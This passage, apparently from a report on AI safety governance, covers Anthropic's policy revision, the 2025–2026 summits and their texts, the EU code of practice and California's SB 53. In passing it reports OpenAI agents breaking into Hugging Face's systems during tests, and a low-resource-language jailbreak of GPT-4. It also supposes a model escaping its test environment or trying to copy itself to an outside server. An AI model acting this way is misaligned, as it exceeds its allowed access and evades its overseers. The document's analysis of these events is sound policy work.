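Critics said that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that no safety commitment from an AI company was worth anything. Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

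Anthropic did give that warning, but it was narrower at first. Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Both versions put the exception in a footnote. Many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic benefited from that impression and did not correct it.

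Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably than they had at first. They had never thought that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break under pressure. The reports also cover some models that the company uses only internally, which the public would otherwise know little about. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments, and a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They add that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

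Gallagher argues instead that the old policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it bound only Anthropic. The Seoul commitments were supposed to solve that problem, since Anthropic's main American rivals had signed the same promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. The text contained no exception for a company whose competitors were less careful. If Anthropic had trusted the other signatories to keep the promise, it would have had much less reason to abandon its own.

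In its framework of February 2025, published shortly before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind already warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta limited some of the security measures in its framework to what was "commercially practicable". By July 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

Anthropic can argue that it kept to the Seoul text. The clause that lets approaches evolve refers to all the commitments, including the one on stopping, and calls only for a public explanation, which Anthropic gave at length. But the clause's stated reason for this freedom is the changing state of the science. That reason covers Anthropic's difficulties with testing but not its worries about competitors.

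The company has revised the policy four more times since February, according to METR's *Published company policies*. It was evidently still willing to hold back a product when it thought that was right, as it did with Claude Mythos that spring. The Seoul promise was meant for cases where a company would rather go ahead with a launch, and no signatory appears to have cancelled or delayed one and cited the promise as the reason.

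## The Paris and New Delhi summits, the Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By then the French hosts had widened the agenda well beyond safety, and the Indian government widened it further a year later. Two smaller meetings in the autumn of 2026, one called by President Emmanuel Macron and the other by King Charles, focused again on keeping advanced AI under control.

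### The Paris summit of February 2025

The summits began as a way for governments to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI, according to TIME. France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit, co-chaired it with India and brought in people from more than 100 countries. Participants discussed jobs, energy use and AI for public services as well as safety, and Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

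About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's closing declaration. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not name the companies that had missed the deadline or ask anything more of them. One of those companies was Mistral, France's leading AI developer, so a public review would have embarrassed the host. Two outside groups, METR and The Midas Project, checked the companies' compliance.

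The companies that had missed the deadline now had no new one, and none had published a safety framework by the end of the year.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government found the declaration unclear about how global governance would work in practice, and weak on national security. Sceptics thought Britain was following Washington's lead, which Downing Street denied.

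### What the companies promised in New Delhi

About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit, whereas TIME reported that hundreds of thousands came to New Delhi for India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Attendees quoted in NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) found it far more open than earlier summits but saw fewer senior policymakers there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits' focus had moved from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world effects.

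The United States and China were among the 88 countries and international organisations that supported the closing declaration, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Three more countries joined within days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration had seven themes, such as democratising access to AI resources, which the organisers called "chakras". CeSIA, a French AI safety research group, counted 15 uses of the word "voluntary" in the text. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* compares the themes to spiritual aspirations.

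The companies made their promises in a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of 19 February. They agreed to two things:

1. They would publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their AI systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills.
2. They would do more to test their models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists eleven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves Amazon and Cohere off its list.

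The first promise required little of the two best-known signatories. Anthropic had been publishing reports on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September. If the promise has an effect, it should be easier to see at companies that had published less.

The second promise, to make models more reliable in other languages, matters for safety because safeguards can fail in those languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University translated harmful requests into less common languages, such as Zulu. By trying several languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards for 79% of the requests. A developer that tests its safeguards only in English could miss this weakness. But the companies could keep their promise by testing how well a model answers questions in Hindi, without testing whether it refuses dangerous ones.

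Neither promise covered dangerous capabilities, outside testers or when to stop a release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks such as loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, was glad that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

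The heads of the leading companies were calling for much more around the same time. CeSIA quotes Sam Altman suggesting the world might need an international body for AI like the one for nuclear energy, and Dario Amodei arguing that a global treaty with verification was possible. Demis Hassabis wanted a minimum set of shared standards. CeSIA partly blames the Trump administration for the weak declaration, because its representative, Michael Kratsios, "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That position explains why governments did not agree on a treaty, but it explains the companies' text less well, because the companies could have promised outside testing or regular safety reports without any government's agreement.

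### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron tried again on 9 November 2026, with a much smaller meeting. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that about 50 people took part in person or by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Seven weeks earlier, leaders from more than 20 countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign that appeal, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* notes, but it now had its own, the Paris Call.

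Stanciuc reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Several of the companies are not frontier developers. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters.

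Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussion. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Call and the White House accord of September.

The full text appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In its most concrete promise, developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use improves on pledges that apply only to released products, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own tests. The promise can't cover every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download, and Mistral and several other signatories publish their weights.

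The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluations by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that does no outside testing could argue that doing none is its existing practice. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors a week later, but it is very unlikely to have negotiated them all in that time.

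The signatories say they are committed to early warning systems for incidents, but they only "recognize the value" of improving existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. If a model at Larch, the invented developer, broke out of its test environment, the Paris Call would not clearly require Larch to tell anyone. Macron nevertheless announced that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" to better outside evaluation, sharing of alerts and developer responsibility. After Bletchley, British ministers had made a similarly generous claim about testing.

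In one stricter-sounding passage of the Paris Call, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This could matter a good deal in a country with demanding standards. Elsewhere, a company has little to comply with, and the Paris Call sets no deadline for governments to write standards.

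CeSIA objected that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. This gap is especially serious for the shutdown promise, because Larch could build an excellent switch for stopping its models and never decide which test result would lead it to use it. The Seoul text at least required each company to set its own threshold. Shared limits would also stop Larch from choosing a higher threshold than its competitors.

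Britain had changed its position since the previous year, and the Dutch government lists it as a signatory, along with Japan and Sierra Leone. In 2025 Britain had objected that the declaration was weak on security. The text it has now backed is mostly about security, and the United States did not sign it. This makes Britain's original explanation more believable, although it also had a different prime minister by the time it signed. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

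### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles met AI leaders, including Hassabis and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions of international affairs, had run a preparatory discussion with Chinese participants before the Bletchley summit. After the Dumfries House meeting, it held confidential talks to agree on a text. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) announced the result on 4 December, and the King gave a reception at Buckingham Palace.

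According to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026), the ten principles present AI as an essential engine of progress that must serve people and the environment. They say AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that nobody should hold power over it without being accountable. Humans should remain accountable where the stakes are highest, in both the physical and digital worlds. Other principles call for a fair division of benefits and burdens, more fulfilling work, and wider access to education.

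The principle closest to frontier safety is that caution at the frontier is common sense. Like the Asilomar principle against cutting corners, it is hard to break. The Ditchley Foundation explains that the principles were meant to offer values and limits for judging choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them and said that engineers now had to put them into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being ready to intervene. These steps would be easier to check than the principles themselves.

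It is unclear which companies, if any, are bound by the principles. The Ditchley Foundation lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff contributed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. George Osborne of OpenAI said the company welcomed the principles, but that is not a promise to follow them.

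The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the drafting. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell whether someone proposed a firmer principle and a company had it removed. Hassabis was more specific at the launch than the principles were. He said developers should build AI as a tool, not as a fully autonomous or conscious entity. The Ditchley Foundation says the principles cannot settle that question.

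The conversations at the September meeting in Scotland may have affected safety practice more than the principles published about eleven weeks later. Britain's AI minister credited the meeting with bringing together ministers and executives before the United States dropped its objection to AISI's early testing of American models. He had good reason to be polite about the King, but he was describing a specific change, and the order of events fits his account.

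### Comparing the four texts

| Text | Task for developers | Date | Measure | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Publish usage data; test in more languages | None reported | None reported | Usage data only |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Disclose known risks; support outside evaluation; build shutdown mechanisms | None | National standards, where they exist | Non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format |
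| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None specific | None announced | None announced | None announced |

The lack of dates is the most surprising weakness, because organisers already knew from the Seoul commitments that a deadline could work. The White House has also set dates for the companies that signed its accord. The Paris Call's signatories could, for example, have promised that by June 2027 an outside evaluator would confirm that each developer could stop every copy of a model on its own computers within an hour. The public could then have checked whether they kept the promise, without learning how the mechanism works.

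The Paris Call has the most useful reporting duty of the four. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would make it easier to compare two developers' tests for biological risk, for example, which today requires working from two differently organised model cards. But nobody has said who will run the repository or when it will open, and each company will presumably have considerable influence over which results count as sensitive.

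### Whether broad summits weakened the demands

Frontier models affect people almost everywhere, which is a good reason to invite more countries. A government left out of the discussion depends on the companies, or on a few richer countries, to tell it about the risks. Rules written by only a handful of governments would also be harder to defend elsewhere. A narrower summit might not have produced the New Delhi promise on languages, since the governments of English-speaking countries have less reason to notice the problem it addresses.

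A text has to satisfy everyone who signs it, which limits what it can demand of developers. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which demanded almost nothing of developers, but neither signed the slightly more demanding Paris Call. Some policymakers told Nolan that Paris had begun a shift from governance to commerce, and that New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years. A government that wants companies to announce investments at its summit is in a weak position to criticise their safety policies there.

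The hosts' priorities seem to have mattered more than the number of countries. In Seoul, the British and South Korean governments asked for a particular document by a particular date, while in New Delhi the Indian government asked for data on jobs and better performance in other languages. The number of countries can't be the whole explanation, because the companies signed separate texts at both summits, so 91 governments and organisations did not have to agree on what Google or OpenAI promised. Fewer companies signed in New Delhi than in Seoul, but they promised less about safety. The Dumfries House talks were small and private, yet they produced the vaguest text of 2026.

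A large summit could therefore still get specific safety commitments if a smaller group negotiated them with the developers beforehand. But each host would have to want this, and the host changes with each summit.

### Proposals to keep track of promises

Some researchers have called for a small permanent secretariat to provide continuity between summits. The confusion over who signed what in 2026 makes a good case for one. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, with a note that the list is still being updated. The Dutch list has nine countries and nine companies, and does not include Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word from the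 same sentence.

A secretariat could keep one official text and one list of signatories, collect progress reports, and remind the next host which promises were due. It would cost far less than a summit. It could not force a company to answer, but it would make a failure to answer easier to notice, and embarrassment has already led Google to disclose when it had given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

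CeSIA wants a much stronger body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. An equivalent for AI would draw up shared red lines and check that developers respected them. CeSIA admits that data centres differ from nuclear plants but thinks some of the methods would transfer. Inspectors would need the cooperation of the countries where the leading developers work, and the American government has rejected the idea. Other countries could start without the United States, as CeSIA suggests, but they would have no right to inspect most of the leading developers.

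More than 300 prominent figures backed the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, an international appeal for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The Paris Call, signed less than two months before that deadline, contained no red lines.

The next summit will take place in Switzerland in 2027, and the Swiss government has said it wants to return to governance. The government could begin tracking promises without a treaty or secretariat by asking every company that signed in Seoul, New Delhi or Paris what it has done since. It could publish the replies before the summit opens, along with the names of the companies that did not reply.

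## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

A company that breaks a promise it made at a summit risks little more than bad publicity, but European Union law now requires some of what companies promised. The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and covers *general-purpose* models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on companies whose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU as a whole. Under Article 55, these companies must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

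Article 55 does not specify which tests are good enough or how much delay is undue. A code of practice was supposed to fill in such details, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked thirteen independent experts to write one. About a thousand people and organisations took part. They knew from the start that even companies that disliked the code would have to obey the Act.

### What a company gains by signing

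Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. However, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must find its own way to show that it meets them. *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by the American law firm Wilson Sonsini, warns that such companies may face closer scrutiny. Larch, the invented developer, can sign, follow the code's procedure for outside testing and keep a record that it did. Otherwise, it has to persuade the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, that another arrangement works equally well.

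Only the code's safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk, and it applies to few companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have such models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

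### Nine months of drafting

The thirteen experts chaired four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and responsibility within companies. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and gave participants two weeks to comment. They received 354 responses and published a second draft on 19 December, three weeks after the deadline for comments. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) admitted that the experts might not have got round to the passages they had left unchanged. A third draft followed in March 2025. The final text was due by 2 May but came out on 10 July, three weeks before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect.

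The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists the Seoul commitments among its sources. Its clause on what companies may leave out of their published reports repeats the Seoul exception for commercial secrets almost word for word. Within six months of the Seoul summit, part of a voluntary pledge had become a proposed way to comply with the law.

The second draft also proposed numerical indicators. One was the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the indicators and tightened the reporting duties instead. The loss was probably small, because a company could have scored 100% with badly chosen levels.

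### Outside evaluation

Under the first draft, companies would commit to "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model. The drafters asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary, and how to account for the shortage of organisations that could do it well.

The final text is much more precise. Independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own staff, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is no more dangerous than one it has already shown to be acceptable. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable in a young field, but a company could abuse it by offering terms that no good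 evaluator would accept.

Under the code, evaluators should also have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks, which matches the four weeks that the biologists in the Larch example asked for. The five days they got with a restricted model would be very hard to defend under the code. Companies also may not store or analyse what evaluators type into a model without the evaluators' permission. The British government's testers had secured a similar promise in 2023.

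The AI industry resisted outside evaluation, according to a nonprofit participant in the drafting quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The participant called this resistance "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The requirement for outside evaluation survived and became more detailed between the first draft and the last.

### The list of risks

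The first draft named six systemic risks that every company would have to assess:

1. Cyberattacks
2. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
3. Loss of control over AI
4. The use of AI to automate AI research
5. Large-scale persuasion and manipulation
6. Large-scale discrimination

The second draft made automated research part of the loss-of-control risk and added a weaker category of risks for companies to consider. Google and Microsoft then argued that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained both companies' lobbying papers and found that they made this argument in identical words. The third draft moved discrimination to the weaker category.

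According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, the drafters reasoned that other businesses build products on a general-purpose model in ways its developer can't foresee, so those businesses should answer for products that violate people's rights. The change was exactly what the two companies had asked for, though the argument is a respectable one and may have convinced the drafters regardless of who made it. Civil society groups objected to the change, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights.

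The critics got part of what they wanted. The final list contains only four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. However, companies must also list other risks that could be systemic, and the code's examples include threats to privacy and non-discrimination. Larch would have to consider discrimination, but it could decide that its model posed no systemic risk of that kind and do nothing more about it.

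This had little effect on the dangers that safety frameworks usually cover. Weapons and cyberattacks were on the list from the first draft to the last, and developers were already testing for both. One of the drafters' criteria for including a risk was that somebody had already shown how to assess it. This made the list practical, but it also favoured risks that companies had chosen to study.

### Incident reports

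Under the first draft, companies would set up a process for reporting serious incidents, but the draft gave no deadlines. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), sets a deadline for the first report that depends on the kind of harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident.

| Harm | First report due within |
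|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company has to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. None of the pledges companies signed at summits or at the White House set a timetable like this. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the five-day deadline appears to have applied. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI met it, because the AI Office has to keep such reports confidential.

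The drafters weakened the proposed rule on near misses. The first draft had companies report near misses as well as incidents, but under the final text, a company mentions them to the AI Office mainly when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. If one of Larch's models tries to copy itself to an outside server and a filter stops it, Larch should take the attempt into account in its own risk assessment, but the incident rules don't require a separate report.

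### More for the regulator, less for the public

The code requires a *model report* for each model, setting out the tests, the safeguards and the case for release. The first draft required the report to match the documents that a company used for its own decisions. Some participants objected that lawyers would then insist on approving research into risks before staff could begin it. The second draft replaced this requirement with a request that companies explain their reasoning.

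Under the first draft, companies would also have published their frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. The final text calls only for summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Unlike the public, the AI Office receives the full framework, as well as the model report by the time the model goes on sale. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Google took 34 days to publish its full safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the code, the AI Office would have had the report by then, but Google would have had no firm deadline for publishing even a summary.

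### Unequal access to the drafters

Developers attended workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not join. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigated the process with the German group LobbyControl, about 350 other organisations could attend only larger meetings. There they submitted questions in advance, voted for each other's questions, and could not unmute themselves to speak. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

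Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. This was true, but a participant with one vote on a list of questions has much less influence than one who can explain a problem to the chairs in person.

The Commission denied any "structural favouring", and its spokesperson said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the second draft, which lists workshops for developers as a separate part of the process. A better defence would have been that the chairs needed to know what companies could do, and that the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. In their statement of July 2025, the chairs did not address the complaint about access. They said that the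 safety chapter incorporated feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, and that writing it had involved "difficult trade-offs".

In June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups were taking the Commission to the European Ombudsman over consultancies it had hired to support the drafting. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, also worked with Microsoft. Later that month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission. He and Oueslati argued that officials had come to measure the code's success by whether the companies signed it, so the companies could get a weaker text by threatening not to sign.

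### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere, IBM and Aleph Alpha. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms that may never build a model the safety chapter applies to. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

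Meta did not sign the code. In a confidential paper of early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to innovation, and it argued in public that the requirements went beyond the Act. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before anyone had seen the final text. Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta announced only that it would not sign without significant changes. Either the changes that followed did not satisfy Meta, or its objections were never mainly about the wording. Nvidia, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

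Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. By signing the code, it agreed to adopt one for any model that poses systemic risk, and this time a regulator can ask to see it.

### Changes in company documents

It is hard to show that any company rewrote its documents to fit the code. A framework document that METR (2025) published in November has sections called "Similarly safe or safer models" and "Risk acceptance determination", phrases so specific to the code that they almost certainly came from it. But METR is a research nonprofit, so these headings don't show that a developer changed its own framework, let alone its tests.

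xAI published its fuller framework in August 2025, the month in which the Act's rules took effect. The timing fits the code, though xAI also owed a finished framework under the Seoul commitments. If the code hastened the document, it did not stop xAI from dropping its draft thresholds.

The code requires companies to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Anthropic may have had that rule in mind when it promised in February 2026 to produce regular risk reports, but it gave other reasons for revising its policy.

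The code's rules on responsibility offer a clearer test because they call for a role most companies had not described: an executive in charge of monitoring systemic risk who does not also run research or products. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve frameworks they scored no credit for such a role. Some of those companies may have created it since, or described it in the full framework they sent to the AI Office. Published frameworks become a poorer guide to what companies do as the regulator receives more detail and the public gets only summaries.

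Outside evaluation is even harder to attribute to the code, because several developers used outside testers before the code existed, and the inspections at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 had more immediate causes.

### Enforcement

The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gave companies time to adjust. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. By December 2026, it had therefore been able to penalise companies over new models for at most four months. The Commission had also said that the AI Office would support signatories who fell short, rather than penalise them, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

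Enforcement depends on whether the AI Office can judge what companies send it. An unredacted model report is of little use if nobody there can tell whether its biological tests are sound. In July 2025 the chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as aggressively as Britain's AISI, which had attracted experts from the leading developers even though it had no law to enforce. They also proposed reviewing the code regularly, perhaps every two years.

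The code may require less than the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in February 2026, after a member of the European Parliament complained about the rules on energy use. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, but the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. Energy use has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a similar gap in the safety chapter would let a company follow the code without complying with the Act.

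### The law and the discussion

Meta is subject to the Act but did not sign the code. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers, including Meta, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The other four had all signed at least the code's safety chapter. If companies improved their frameworks whether or not they signed, the law was probably the main reason. California's SB 53 also requires a published framework, so the European law may not have been the only one that mattered.

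The Act is also the reason so many companies signed. The code gave them an easier way to meet their existing legal obligations, which no summit could offer. Without the Act, the thirteen experts and thousand participants would have produced another set of recommendations.

The discussion had more effect on what the companies have to do. Nemitz and Oueslati note that the Commission would have had to write rules itself if the code had failed, so some detailed requirements would probably have come anyway. But officials working alone might not have chosen five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach, or given evaluators 20 business days and a model without its usual safeguards. They might also have kept discrimination on the list of compulsory risks, since much of the influence that can be traced to particular participants came from companies that asked for looser requirements.

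Outside evaluation is the best example of what the discussion added. Article 55 requires companies to test their models but does not require testing by anyone else. If independent laboratories start to get four weeks with unrestricted models before release, the people who wrote the code will deserve much of the credit, though companies will be following it largely because of the Act.

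## Expert panels for lawmakers in California and the US Senate

Politicians in California and Washington consulted experts while still debating whether to pass an AI law, whereas the experts who drafted the European code worked under an existing law. California enacted a law a year after its governor asked for advice. The US Senate held nine meetings in 2023 with some of the best-known people in technology, but Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law.

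### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. It would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it. Eight Californian members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers it addressed were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

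Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to rules that were not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That is, he wanted rules based on evidence of what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

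He then set up the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited public comments. In the draft, the group suggested that outside parties should evaluate advanced models, according to CalMatters, a news organisation that covers state politics. The group also asked lawmakers to consider protecting whistle-blowers and creating a system to keep the government informed.

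The final version appeared on 17 June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), with 23 authors, many of them from Stanford and Berkeley. Under the approach they called "trust but verify", companies would design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence for them, and others would check that evidence.

### What SB 53 took from the report

Wiener introduced his next bill, SB 53, on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy, a service that tracks legislation. That was two months before the draft report, so the working group can't have prompted the bill. The early version contained protections for whistle-blowers and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents in July, after the final report. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill was meant to carry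 out the report's recommendations. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also cites the report among its reasons. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The order of events is therefore better evidence of the working group's influence on some clauses than on others. The group may have strengthened the case for protecting whistle-blowers, but the bill already protected them. The group did not invent the duty to publish a framework either, since sixteen companies had already promised in Seoul to publish one. It probably deserves the most credit for making that duty and incident reports acceptable to the governor.

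| Subject | Working group's advice | SB 53 | Missing from the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Disclose how companies manage risks | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Incidents | Create a reporting system | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Many incidents during companies' own tests |
| Whistle-blowers | Protect them | Covers employees whose work involves the most serious risks | Most other employees, and contractors |
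| Outside checks | Have independent parties evaluate models | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Any duty to use one |

The last row shows the biggest departure from the group's advice. The July version of the bill required outside audits from 2030, which the Assembly committee presented as a way to implement the report, but the September version dropped them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistle-blowers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Under the final text, an engineer who notices something dangerous outside their own job may not be protected.

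The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to update key definitions, such as which companies count as large developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's Department of Technology can now only recommend that the legislature change them. SB 53 follows the working group's proposals for trusting developers much more closely than its proposals for verifying their claims.

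### Compliance in 2026

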